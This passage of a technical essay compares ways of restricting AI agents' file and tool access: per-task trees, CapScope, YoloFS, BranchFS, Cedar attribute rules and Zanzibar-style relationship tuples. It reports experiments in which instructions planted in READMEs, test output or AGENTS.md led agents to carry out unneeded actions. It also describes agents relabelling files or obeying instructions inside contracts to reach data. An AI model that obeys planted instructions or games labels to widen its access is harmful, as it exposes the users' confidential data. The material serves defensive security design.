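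The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. One agent coordinated, another ran the tests, a third edited the code and a fourth checked the repair. The researchers planted an instruction to make an unneeded change or run an unneeded program in one of five places, such as the README file or the output of the tests. They ran every combination three times under four sets of rules, for 300 runs in all:

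| Rules | Planted action carried out | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Giving the task its own policy helped only moderately. At least one agent had to be able to edit the code, so the policy let every agent edit it, including the one that had just read the planted instruction. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 runs, but the agent proposing it usually lacked permission to carry it out. The three attacks that succeeded all came through AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents.

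These results suggest that one tree per task is too big when several agents share the work. For the Acme job, the agent that reads the contracts doesn't need the mail file, and the agent that sends the email needs only the summary. Plan 9 would allow this division because its name spaces belong to processes.

The experiment used only one model, qwen3.5-flash. The planted actions were ordinary writes and commands, which separating testing from editing is well suited to stop. All four sets of rules also let agents read the project by default, so the figures don't measure how well rules can restrict reading, which is most of what the Acme task requires.

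CapScope was also slow. Its median run took 208 seconds, and five runs hit the 900-second limit. In many of the slow runs, the model kept repeating a refused action, which a user watching the agent could have stopped. Of the seven failed repairs, three passed their tests but ran out of time. In two more, the testing agent found the right edit, but the workflow never passed it to an agent that could make it.

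### Choosing the contents before the agent has looked

In the remaining two failures, the initial prediction left out permission to write to the source code, so no agent could make the repair. Any tree built in advance can omit a permission that the task turns out to need.

Zhong and colleagues found similar problems in ordinary use. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and judged that rigid policies contributed to 130 of them. Some policies were so loose that agents damaged files within the project, while others blocked legitimate work until users turned off the protection. Public reports over-represent failures, so the counts don't show how often a fixed boundary causes problems.

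Zhou and Zhang propose granting permissions in stages. The user first allows limited exploration, the agent looks for a plan that fits the permissions it has, and any expansion needs separate approval. The Acme agent could begin with a read-only list of the names in the five Acme folders, then ask for the ten contracts.

This works if the names identify the contracts. If they don't, the agent has to open all 100 files in those folders to find out which ones are signed, and narrowing the tree afterwards doesn't remove the other 90 from its context. It would be better to give the search to a separate agent that can't send anything and returns only the paths of the ten signed contracts. The agent that writes the summary would then start with a fresh context and a tree of those ten files.

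Common sandboxes make it awkward to give a running program more access. Docker and Bubblewrap fix the visible tree when a program starts, and Landlock can tighten the rules on a running program but not relax them. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that can pause a program when it tries to open a file no rule covers and ask the user what to do. The user can allow access once or add a lasting rule for the path.

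The evaluation of YoloFS used 112 short tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, many of which involved files outside the project. Claude Code completed 99 percent of them with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, while the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex completed every task, also with an average of 0.4 questions. Gemini CLI completed only 75 percent, mostly because its fixed rules blocked access to files outside the project.

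A script answered the questions in this test and always allowed access. The results therefore show that asking about files can keep interruptions low, but not whether people would refuse the right requests. YoloFS also saves rules for future sessions in the same project, so a file that a user allows for one task may stay open to the next, in which case the tree is no longer private to one task.

### Writing changes back

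The Acme agent only reads the contracts, but many tasks have to change the original files. If a file is attached as writable, the agent's edits, including any mistakes, change the original immediately. The usual alternative is *copy-on-write*, in which the agent sees the original files but the system stores the agent's changes in a separate layer. After the program finishes, *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agent code, can apply these changes, discard them or keep them for later.

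Some coding agents instead use Git's worktree feature, which gives each task a full copy of the project's working files. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) objects that this copies files the agent will never touch. It also argues that worktrees work best for text, while much other work involves large or binary files. The PDF contracts would be an example.

Copy-on-write is fast enough to use for every task. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) found that the BranchFS file system creates a private view in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original folder holds 100 files or 10,000. Applying a megabyte of changes took about 2 milliseconds.

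Deciding whether to apply the changes is harder. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage to the project. YoloFS showed the agent which files had changed, and the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal result. YoloFS still held those changes back because only the user can apply them, but the user then had to spot what the agent had missed.

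Other people may also change the originals while the agent works. BranchFS avoids conflicts by making the original folder read-only until a branch finishes. When several branches compete, it accepts only the first to commit. That suits an agent trying three fixes for one bug, but a company can't stop its sales staff from editing files whenever an agent is busy.

Names also cause trouble here. When a user approves changes, YoloFS puts each changed file at its path in the original tree. If a colleague has moved the contract in the meantime, the company could end up with the old version in one place and the agent's version in another. BranchFS has a related limitation. When a file has two names, changing it through one breaks its connection to the other.

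### Services that are not files

Plan 9 could attach remote machines because those machines used the same file protocol. Most online services don't, so somebody has to write a program that presents their data as files, and keep it working when the service changes. AC4A's mapping from calls to resources requires much the same work. Even in Plan 9, Pike and colleagues kept process creation, network addresses and shared memory out of the file tree, because reading and writing files represented them poorly.

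*AgentS4D* routes each task's mail, messages and web requests through controlled substitute services that record what the agent does. This works for a benchmark, where the researchers own the mail server and nobody is waiting for the message, but a company's agent has to reach a real account manager.

Discarding a task's private tree also doesn't undo network activity or other effects outside the tree. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this limit in BranchFS and suggest holding such actions until the user accepts the branch. That would work for the Acme task, which sends its only message at the end, but not for an agent that has to email a supplier and read the reply before choosing what to order, because the supplier can't reply until the email is sent.

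## The case for rules over attributes

Building a private tree for the Acme task means listing ten files before the agent starts. Supporters of attribute-based access control (ABAC) would describe the files instead. The manager wants signed Acme contracts from five departments, and each part of that request is a fact about a document: its customer, whether it is signed, and which department holds it. On this view, access should depend on such facts, and a document's folder is at most one more of them.

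The standard account is Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues' *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies. An *attribute* is a name with a value, such as status = signed. An ABAC system grants or denies a request by testing rules against the attributes of the requester and the resource, and against *environment conditions* such as the time of day.

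Hu and colleagues argue that older methods, such as access control lists and roles, require someone to connect users to resources in advance. When a decision depends on several facts, such as a person's job, location and recent training, administrators end up creating a role for every combination. A rule avoids this. In their example, all nurse practitioners in cardiology may view the records of heart patients. The rule also covers a nurse who joins next week and a record that a doctor creates tomorrow, without anyone editing it.

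The guide treats lists and roles as special cases of ABAC that test only a person's identity or role. A subtree grant is also a special case, one that tests only a resource's position. ABAC is attractive for agents because a manager can usually describe the files a task needs without knowing their names or locations.

### From request to answer

Hu and colleagues divide the work of a decision among several components. For an agent that asks to read /sales/acme/renewal.pdf, it goes roughly like this:

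1. The *policy enforcement point* intercepts the request and passes it to the *policy decision point*.
2. The decision point finds the rules that apply.
3. A *policy information point* supplies the attributes those rules mention, such as the file's customer and status.
4. The decision point evaluates the rules, settles any conflict between them, and returns an answer.
5. The enforcement point hands over the file or refuses.

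These components can run in different parts of a company, so authorizing a read of one document may involve fetching attributes from several sources, which takes time. Systems can reduce the delay by fetching attributes early or keeping copies of them, but a copy may be out of date when the decision point uses it.

The guide already allows for requests made by software. It warns that if a program uses only its own credentials, the system can't tell which person it is acting for. An agent's request therefore needs attributes for both the agent and the user it acts for.

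### The Acme contracts as one rule

Suppose the company records a customer and a department for every file, and a status for every contract. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), one rule covers the reading part of the task:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"acme-summary",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource is File
)
when {
  resource.customer == "acme" &&
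  resource has status &&
  resource.status == "signed" &&
  ["sales", "legal", "finance", "support", "delivery"]
    .contains(resource.department)
};
```

The rule permits the ten contracts, and Cedar refuses the other 7,990 files because nothing permits them. AC4A's second tree gave the same result and needed the same labels, but the rule is easier to adapt. To permit only the contracts that expire this year, the rule would need one more condition instead of another tree, provided the company records expiry dates.

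Suppose the sales folder for Acme also contains a draft, extension.pdf. At 10:00 the agent asks to read it and Cedar denies the request. At 10:20 Acme signs, and an employee changes the file's status. At 10:30 the agent asks again and gets the file, although nobody has changed the rule. Hu and colleagues count this as a strength of ABAC, because access changes when the facts change, without further administration.

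Whether access should extend to a new contract depends on what the manager meant. A summary of Acme's current contracts should include the new one. But if the manager had looked at ten documents and approved those, the agent can now read an eleventh that the manager never considered. Requiring a signing date before the start of the task would limit access to the original ten.

Attribute changes work less well for revoking access. If the company withdraws a contract and changes its status, Cedar denies the next read, but the agent may already have the text. Zhou and Zhang note that a saved result can outlast access to its source, and they list this among the difficulties of controlling agents.

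### How Cedar combines rules

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) divides a rule into three parts. The *effect* is permit or forbid. The *scope*, in parentheses, limits the principal, action and resource. The *conditions* after `when` or `unless` test attributes and can also use the context, a record of facts about the request such as the time or the sender's internet address.

Principals, actions and resources are all *entities* in Cedar, and an entity can have parents. If a file's parent is its folder, the test `resource in Folder::"/sales/acme"` is true for everything beneath that folder, so granting access to a subtree takes one line. Unlike in a strict tree, an entity can also have several parents, as long as no entity is its own ancestor. The renewal contract could belong to both its folder and a collection called signed-contracts.

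A forbid rule overrides every permit rule, whatever order they come in, so a company can forbid agents to read salary files and be sure that no later permit rule makes an exception. But deleting the forbid rule may activate a forgotten permit rule, the same problem that worried Saltzer about Multics.

Missing labels cause a less obvious problem. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error when it makes a decision. Reading an attribute that doesn't exist causes such an error. Ignoring a permit rule is safe, since it can only reduce access, but ignoring a forbid rule is not. Suppose a rule forbids agents to read any file whose `confidential` attribute is true, and somebody uploads a file without that attribute. Cedar would ignore the forbid rule, so a broad permit rule elsewhere would let the agent read the file.

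Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance by comparing the rules with a *schema*, which lists the attributes of each type of entity. If an attribute is optional, a rule must check that it exists before using it, which is why the Acme rule contains `resource has status`. But a valid rule can still mishandle unlabelled files. For example, a rule that forbids access when the confidential label exists and is true doesn't block unlabelled files. It is safer to forbid agents to read any file that isn't labelled as cleared.

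### What the analysis can prove

Cedar's designers also wanted to answer questions about what a set of rules allows. Their analysis translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. To compare old rules with new ones, it looks for a request r and data d such that

allowed_old(r, d) ≠ allowed_new(r, d).

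If the solver finds such a pair, it reports it. If none exists, the two sets allow exactly the same requests on any data. Cedar has no general loops, which helps make exact answers possible.

Cutler and colleagues demonstrate the analysis on a small to-do list application. They replaced two rules with one. The first had let users create lists and see their own, and the second had barred interns from creating lists. The solver's output showed that, after the change, an intern could no longer see his own lists. Each such check took an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve across their example applications.

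The analysis is more useful when a change looks harmless. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The exception now blocks fewer orders, though the added condition may make it look stricter, and the analysis reports the new rule as more permissive. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

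These proofs cover only the rules as written. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and then a rule that allows amounts under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The analysis can't detect this mismatch by itself, because it is given only the rule. For the Acme task, it could prove that no rule lets the agent read a file unless its status is "signed", but not that anybody had signed the file.

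### Cedar between an agent and its tools

AWS made Cedar rules for agents generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the rules. Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or in plain language, which a language model translates into Cedar. According to AWS's post on the choice of Cedar, the service validates and analyses the translation, and won't attach a set of rules to a gateway if it finds logical errors such as conflicts. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block.

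*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that systems should authorise each tool call when it happens, instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start.

But the gateway can't enforce the Acme rule as written. AWS's *Schema constraints* specifies that the resource in every rule must be the gateway itself. A rule can otherwise use facts about the caller, the tool's name and the tool's arguments. If the agent calls a file-reading tool with the argument /sales/acme/renewal.pdf, the rule can test that path but can't look up the file's status. An administrator who protects files this way therefore has to write rules about names, even in an attribute language. Rules also have to match patterns in the identifiers of callers who identify themselves through AWS's own identity service,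 because those callers carry no other attributes.

One solution is for the company to offer a search tool that takes the attributes customer and status as arguments. A Cedar rule could then require the status to be "signed", and the tool's own code would have to return only signed contracts. Another solution is a second check where the data is stored. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a system in which Cedar decides whether the agent may call a database tool, and the data store then uses the user's attributes to limit which rows and columns the tool returns.

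AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a rule can use the current time. The post on why AWS chose Cedar includes a rule that compares an order's date with the current time, but the schema page lists the tool's input as the only context available. If the schema page is right, a rule at the gateway can't expire on its own.

### Tags and conditions in the cloud

Cloud providers have also added attributes to the permission systems that protect their resources directly. AWS's older permission policies identify resources by long names, with wildcards to cover groups of them. A company that wanted each project team to manage its own virtual machines had to list the machines or give them names that followed a pattern. AWS then let administrators attach *tags* (attributes such as project = apollo) to users and resources. One policy can now let users restart any machine whose project tag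 matches their own, and it needs no change when the company starts another project.

In Google Cloud, administrators can attach conditions to a grant. A time condition can make the grant expire on a certain date, and a condition on a resource's name can narrow a grant on a whole project to part of it. A condition on tags can pick out resources from different branches of the hierarchy, and a tag on a folder also applies to the projects inside it. Microsoft's Azure has a similar hierarchy and lets administrators restrict a role on a storage account to files with certain tags. That comes close to the Acme rule, because it can treat two files in the same container differently based on how someone has tagged them.

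None of these providers removed its names or hierarchy. An administrator still attaches the grant somewhere, and the condition narrows what it covers.

### Who sets the labels

Whoever sets the labels controls what a rule over attributes allows. If the Acme agent can edit a file's properties, it can mark a confidential price list as a signed Acme contract and then read it, without any component malfunctioning. Hu and colleagues therefore insist that requesters must not be able to change an object's attributes to influence the access decision. This requires a separate permission for changing labels, because in a document store that treats labels as part of the file, an agent allowed to correct a spelling mistake could also relabel the document.

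An agent or an attacker may also be able to influence labels indirectly. The NIST guide allows scanning tools to assign attributes automatically. If a scanner marks every PDF with a signature block as signed, an outsider could send a PDF that looks like a signed Acme contract, and the agent would be allowed to read any instructions the outsider put in it. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a Cedar rule that uses a model's output more directly. A content checker scores the request between 0 and 1, and the rule compares the score with a threshold. The rule always gives the same answer for the same score, but the score is an estimate.

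AWS separates facts that the model can't alter from those it supplies. A customer's tier can come from a signed login token, for example, while the size of an order comes from the agent's tool call. AWS argues that Cedar makes model-supplied values safe by rejecting any outside the permitted range. This works for a refund amount, because the tool pays the same amount that the rule checks, but not for a value that only describes something, such as the date of an order. In AWS's example of a 90-day limit on refunds, the agent supplies that date, so giving a recent date for an old order would satisfy the rule unless the tool checks the date against the order.

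Departments also have to use the same labels for the same things. If the sales department records a contract as "signed" and the legal department writes "executed", the Acme rule misses legal's two contracts. Somebody will probably notice that the agent has too little access. With a forbid rule, the same mismatch gives the agent too much access, which will probably go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues recommend agreed lists of values, or a table that translates between departments' terms.

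A company can sign a file's attributes cryptographically, which reveals later tampering but not a label that was wrong from the start. It can also record who set each label and when somebody last checked it, and write rules that use this information. The Acme rule, for example, could require that a member of the legal department had set the status. Text inside a document needs similar caution. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from information that carries authority to make it. The words "approved for release to all agents" in a contract are evidence of what its author wrote, and the system shouldn't treat them as a label.

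Hu and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining attributes and policies may cost more than ABAC saves. They consider ABAC suitable where users and resources already have many reliable attributes, and advise starting with resources the organisation has documented well. The Acme contracts might qualify, since a company has other reasons to record which contracts are signed, but few companies keep such records for their other files.

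### Who can read this file?

Finding out who can open a file takes some work even in a tree, and a rule over attributes contains no list of readers. Hu and colleagues warn that finding the readers of one object may mean simulating a request from every known user. The main obstacle is that the attributes may be spread across several departments' systems, and the answer changes whenever somebody edits one. If a rule depends on the time or on a user's location, there is no single answer even at a given moment. The computation is a smaller obstacle, since a computer can test 8,000 files quickly.

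Under ABAC, people who are refused access also find it harder to learn why. An access list has an owner who can add a name, but an ABAC refusal may come from any of several attributes. Hu and colleagues recommend a procedure for finding the missing attribute. They also point out that the pattern of grants and refusals can reveal attributes. For example, an agent that knows the Acme rule and fails to open a contract can learn that the contract is unsigned.

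Auditors can answer some of these questions with analysis tools. Cedar's analysis can show whether any possible agent could read a file marked confidential, without a list of existing agents. For security, this can be better than a list of today's readers, because it also covers agents that the company adds later. But an auditor who needs the names of everyone who can open renewal.pdf today still has to collect the current attributes and test each user.

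AWS's newer Greenlight service extends the analysis to sequences of calls. Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026) reports that AWS released a preview on 1 December 2026. The service drafts rules from a company's documents and checks them before an agent runs. Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026) adds that it looks for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), considers this a real advance but says that mathematics can show only that a rulebook is consistent, not that it is right. He also notes that the proofs assume tools correctly report what they did, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly reports success. A rule written for one spelling of a value also doesn't cover another.

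### A tree around the rule

One way to limit the damage from bad labels is to keep a tree as the outer boundary and use attributes only inside it. In Cedar, the company could add a second rule:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"acme-summary",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource
)
unless {
  resource in [
    Folder::"/sales/acme",   Folder::"/legal/acme",
    Folder::"/finance/acme", Folder::"/support/acme",
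    Folder::"/delivery/acme"
  ]
};
```

The agent can now read a file only if the file is in one of the five folders and has the right labels. Wrong labels could expose at most the 100 files in those folders, instead of the previous 8,000. An auditor can see this limit without checking any labels. The limit holds only if the agent can't move files into the folders, because a file's location is now another attribute that determines access.

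The drawback is that access again depends on where a document is filed. If somebody has put a signed Acme contract in /finance/archive, the second rule forbids the agent to read it, though the first would permit it, so the agent leaves it out of the summary. The manager can grant access to another branch, but only after finding out that the contract is there.

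## The case for permissions that follow relationships

A rule about Acme's folders doesn't cover an Acme contract filed in /finance/archive. The company could instead store a link between each contract and its customer, and keep that link when the file moves. *Relationship-based access control* (ReBAC) decides access by following such links. For example, the manager may read a contract because the manager belongs to a group, the group may view a folder, and the folder contains the contract. In this model, a tree is only one pattern of links, and a company can add others as its work requires, including links to an agent's task.

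Google built the best-known ReBAC system to store and check permissions for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works.

### Tuples and rules

Zanzibar stores each link as a *relation tuple*, written `object#relation@user`. The tuple `file:renewal#owner@user:dana` records that Dana owns the renewal contract. (Zanzibar identifies people by number, but names are easier to read.)

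The part after the @ sign can also be a set of users, which Pang and colleagues call a *userset*. For example, `folder:sales-acme#viewer@group:leads#member` lets every member of the leads group view the folder. Group membership uses the same format, as in `group:leads#member@user:manager`, and groups can contain other groups. A tuple can also connect two objects, so `file:renewal#parent@folder:sales-acme` puts the contract in its folder.

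Anyone who can edit a file can normally read it too, but storing a second tuple for every editor of every file would waste space and make changes difficult. Developers therefore write rules, once for each type of object, that derive some relations from others. In the syntax of OpenFGA, an open-source system based on Zanzibar, the rules for the company's files could look like this:

```
type group
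  relations
    define member: [user]

type folder
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define viewer: [user, group#member] or viewer from parent

type file
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define owner:  [user]
    define editor: [user] or owner
    define viewer: [user, group#member] or editor or viewer from parent
```

The last line uses each of Zanzibar's basic rules. The square brackets cover users with a stored viewer tuple (`_this` in Zanzibar's notation). The word `editor` adds the file's editors (`computed_userset`), and `viewer from parent` follows the file's link to its folder and adds the folder's viewers (`tuple_to_userset`).

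The word `or` forms a union. Developers can also use intersection, which admits only users who have both of two relations, and exclusion, which removes some users from a set. As with a forbid rule in Cedar, removing an exclusion may restore access that everyone had forgotten was granted.

### One check by hand

To check whether user U has relation r to object o, Zanzibar first looks for a tuple that names U directly. If there is none, it looks for usersets that might contain U. Leaving out the derived relations, the definition is recursive:

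CHECK(U, o#r) = (a tuple o#r@U exists) or (a tuple o#r@o′#r′ exists, and CHECK(U, o′#r′) holds).

Suppose the company has stored three tuples:

```
file:renewal#parent@folder:sales-acme
folder:sales-acme#viewer@group:leads#member
group:leads#member@user:manager
```

When the manager tries to open the renewal contract, the check proceeds as follows:

```
Is user:manager a viewer of file:renewal?
  Stored viewers of file:renewal:       none
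  Editors of file:renewal:              none, and no owners
  Parent of file:renewal:               folder:sales-acme
    Stored viewers of the folder:       group:leads#member
      Is user:manager a member?         yes
Answer: yes
```

Zanzibar evaluates the alternatives at the same time and cancels the rest once one determines the result. No tuple connects the manager directly to the file, so if the manager leaves the group, deleting the single membership tuple removes access to everything the manager could reach only through the group.

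The links also make it easier to see who can read a file, which is hard with rules over attributes. Zanzibar's Expand request returns the users and groups that have a given relation to an object. According to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, OpenFGA adds requests that list everyone with access to an object, or every object a user can access.

### A folder tree as a special case

If every object has one parent and inherits that parent's viewers, these rules work like the allow policies in Google Cloud. Google built Google Cloud's permission system on Zanzibar. Storing the example company's tree would take 8,408 parent tuples, one for each of the 8,000 files, 400 customer folders and 8 departments.

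The rules work just as well with several parents. In OpenFGA's *Parent-Child Objects*, a user can edit a document by being an editor of any of its parents. If P(r) is the set of r's parents, the earlier formula for inherited grants becomes

E(r) = A(r) ∪ E(p₁) ∪ E(p₂) ∪ …, for every p in P(r).

The renewal contract could therefore belong both to its sales folder and to a collection of signed Acme contracts. But each extra parent can give more people access, so anyone who can add a parent can share the file. Google Drive, one of Zanzibar's clients, later went back to one parent per item.

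Tuples also identify a file by an ID, which doesn't have to contain the file's path. If it doesn't, moving the file changes its parent tuple but not the grants on the file itself. Inherited grants still depend on where the file is, as they do in an ordinary tree.

Sharma and Grossman compare AC4A with Zanzibar and argue that resource trees suit agents that use web pages and APIs. Their argument is plausible for web pages, whose elements already form a tree, but less plausible for ten contracts in five departments.

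### Out-of-date answers

Google keeps copies of Zanzibar's data in more than 30 locations, and some copies lag behind. This can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's viewers and then asks Charlie to add confidential text. If a server checks Bob's access using data from before the removal, Bob can read the new text. The same can happen if Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it. A server that has received the move but not the removal would show Bob the documents.

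Zanzibar prevents this with timestamps that preserve the order of related changes and a token called a *zookie*:

1. Alice removes Bob, and the database records the change at time T0.
2. When Charlie saves the new text, the application checks that Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar returns a zookie containing a later time, T1, which the application stores with the text.
3. When Bob tries to read the document, the application sends the zookie with its check. Zanzibar has to use data at least as recent as T1. That data includes the removal at T0, so Zanzibar refuses.

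Most zookies are old enough that a nearby copy of the data can answer the check, so the protection seldom costs much time.

A zookie stored with a document protects only content added after the permission changed. If nobody edits the document after Bob's removal, Zanzibar may still use older permission data and let Bob read the old text, unless the application sends the zookie from the removal itself. Signed contracts seldom change, so if the manager cancels the Acme task, the zookies stored with the contracts won't stop the agent from reading a few more.

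OpenFGA is modelled on Zanzibar, but its *Query Consistency Modes* page, updated in September 2026, describes tokens like zookies only as a possible future feature. OpenFGA's cache is off by default, so checks use current data. A company that turns the cache on has to request fresh data for the checks that need it, which makes those checks slower. The page's sample code for choosing when to do so appears to have its two branches reversed, because it uses the cache for recently changed documents and requests fresh data for the others.

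In Auth0's hosted service, a deleted tuple may still affect answers for up to 20 seconds after the service last read it from the database, according to the company's *Query Consistency Modes*. An agent can make many calls in that time. SpiceDB, another open-source system, has an equivalent of the zookie, but its developer, AuthZed, warns in *Consistency* that relying only on the default setting for checks can leave a period when the new enemy problem occurs.

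### Speed and scale

At the time of the 2019 paper, Zanzibar stored more than two trillion tuples, which took up close to 100 terabytes. It served over 10 million requests per second on more than 10,000 servers. Checks alone peaked at about 4.2 million per second during a sample week in December 2018.

Response times for the most common kind of check, whose zookies are more than ten seconds old, peaked that week at roughly 3 milliseconds at the median and 11 at the 95th percentile, and reached 93 at the 99.9th. The paper's abstract gives a 95th percentile below 10 milliseconds over three years, so 11 is probably a brief peak. Availability stayed above 99.999 percent over the same three years, which Pang and colleagues say means less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter. The availability figure counts any answer within 5 seconds as a success, or within 15 seconds for checks that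 need very recent data.

These figures show that following links can be fast even for billions of users, but it took Google a lot of engineering. For example, Google built a separate index called Leopard to handle deeply nested groups, and changing one tuple can cause tens of thousands of updates to that index.

### The task as a principal

An agent that acts under the manager's name can use every link the manager has. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* avoids this by treating the task as a separate principal that starts with no permissions. The application writes tuples granting the permissions the task needs when it begins and deletes them when it ends.

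These grants can be narrow. The tuple `tool:slack_send_message#can_call@task:1` lets a task send any message on Slack, while a tuple on a resource within that tool can limit another task to one channel. A condition on a tuple can make the grant expire after ten minutes or allow only two calls. The application has to supply the current time or the number of calls so far, since OpenFGA doesn't count calls.

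Users can also allow a tool for a whole session or for all of an agent's future tasks. This saves them from approving the same tool repeatedly, but the permission outlasts the task that prompted it.

When a company adds tasks to an existing permission model, OpenFGA's guide calls for two checks. One confirms that the user has access to the resource, and the other confirms that the task has permission for the action. If the manager loses access to the legal department's files halfway through the job, the user check fails even though the task's tuples remain. If a contract contains an instruction to open a salary list and the agent tries to follow it, the task check fails even if the manager is allowed to read the list.

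OpenFGA can also verify that the agent making a call is the one working on the task. The rule for a tool can use an intersection, so a call succeeds only if the task has a grant and the calling agent is linked to the task. The application identifies the caller through a *contextual tuple*, which it sends with the check instead of storing. That tuple has to come from code the agent doesn't control, or one agent could pretend to be another.

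An agent that delegates work can share its task with a second agent or create a new task with fewer permissions. The CapScope results suggest that creating a new task is safer.

### Thirteen tuples for the Acme contracts

For the manager's request, the application could write these tuples, assuming that the rules for files also require a link between the agent and the task:

```
file:renewal#read@task:acme-summary
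file:services#read@task:acme-summary
  (eight more, two for each of the other departments)

tool_resource:send_email/account-manager#can_call@task:acme-summary

[at most one call]
agent:summariser#task@task:acme-summary     [expires after 30 minutes]
task:acme-summary#requester@user:manager
```

That makes thirteen tuples: ten for the contracts, one for the email, and one each to connect the task to its agent and its user. Every file read and email requires the agent's link to the task, so an expiry on that link ends all eleven grants at once. The application uses the task's link to its user to determine whose access to check. Auth0 recommends recording the user because an agent working for one user shouldn't be able to use a task that another user created.

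The number of tuples depends on how the company has linked its files:

| What the application grants | Tuples for the task | Files the task may read |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten contracts | 13 | 10 |
| The Acme folder in each of the five departments | 8 | 100 |
| A collection of signed Acme contracts in each of the five departments | 8 | 10 |

The collections give the shortest exact grant because files can have several parents. But somebody has to put the contracts into them, which for the whole company would take another 800 parent tuples, one for each signed contract. The agent would also gain access to any contract that somebody added during the task, as it would with a rule over attributes but not with a grant that names the ten files.

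Someone also has to decide which tuples a request calls for. Hingnikar and Aguiar write in *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring what a user intends "is not a solved problem". Both work for Okta, one on OpenFGA, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

Zanzibar's designers had human users in mind. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that Zanzibar's model has no built-in way to handle an agent that acts for another agent, permissions that change partway through a task, or an output that combines several authorised sources.

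In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) address the first of these with rules that a company can add to its existing ReBAC model. A user can delegate to an agent, which can delegate to further agents. Each agent has a session in one or more *scopes*, such as a department or a project. An agent may view a file only if a human who can view the file has delegated to it, directly or through other agents, and the agent has a session in the file's scope or a scope above that one.

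In their example, Bob can view a folder in the engineering scope and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in that scope, so it can view the folder too. The agent loses access when the hour runs out or somebody ends the session.

Ibrahim and Li prove that adding their rules doesn't change any human's permissions. They also prove that whenever an agent has access, there is a human with the same permission, a valid chain of delegations from that human, and a session in a suitable scope. But that human may not be the one whose request the agent is handling. Suppose one agent serves both the manager and an intern. It could open a session for the intern's task and then use the manager's delegation to read files that the intern can't. Linking each task to its user, as Auth0 recommends, would prevent this if the application checks that user's access.

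Another limitation is that the rules printed in Ibrahim and Li's paper use the same delegation relation for viewing a file and for other permissions such as editing. Ibrahim and Li describe an agent that reads a design document containing an instruction to push code to production. They argue that the agent can't obey because it received only a delegation to read documents. But under the printed rules, restricting the agent to reading would require a condition on the delegation or a separate relation for each action.

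To measure how much their rules slow permission checks, Ibrahim and Li generated data resembling Google Drive and Slack and ran checks with and without the rules on one computer. In the largest case, with about 786,000 tuples, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the rules and 5.3 without them. The mean more than doubled, so some checks were much slower. Part of the difference may come from writing data during the test, because one in five operations in the runs with the rules wrote tuples, while the runs without them only made checks.

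### Grants on everything

A tuple has to name a particular object. Oso's *Google Zanzibar Isn't Flexible* argues that tuples therefore can't directly express common requirements, such as letting an administrator edit all documents, including future ones. Oso sells a competing service, but OpenFGA's own documentation confirms the limit. According to *Public Access*, `user:*` can stand for every user, but a tuple that would let Bob view `document:*` is invalid.

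The workaround is to give all the objects a common ancestor. OpenFGA's *Authorization Model Design Principles* recommends a "system" object whose administrators are also administrators of every organisation linked to it. In the Acme company, a grant on the root folder would work the same way, because every file already inherits from it. A new file needs only a parent tuple, which the application would write anyway. The workaround takes little extra effort for a company that already keeps its files in a tree, and it shows that a ReBAC system can still benefit from a tree.

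Agents seldom need access to every document. A bigger limitation for them is that a tuple also can't describe a group of objects, such as the signed Acme contracts, so the application has to name each contract or rely on a collection that somebody maintains.

Oso also complains that Zanzibar checks whether a user has a relation to an object, while applications need to know whether the user may perform an action. An owner, for example, might be able to delete, archive or transfer a document. Developers therefore define relations with names like `can_delete`, which Oso considers to be permissions. This is a fair point about clarity, but defining permissions as relations doesn't limit what a model can express. The Acme tuples use `read` as a relation, and the checks still give the right answers.

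### Times, amounts and other attributes

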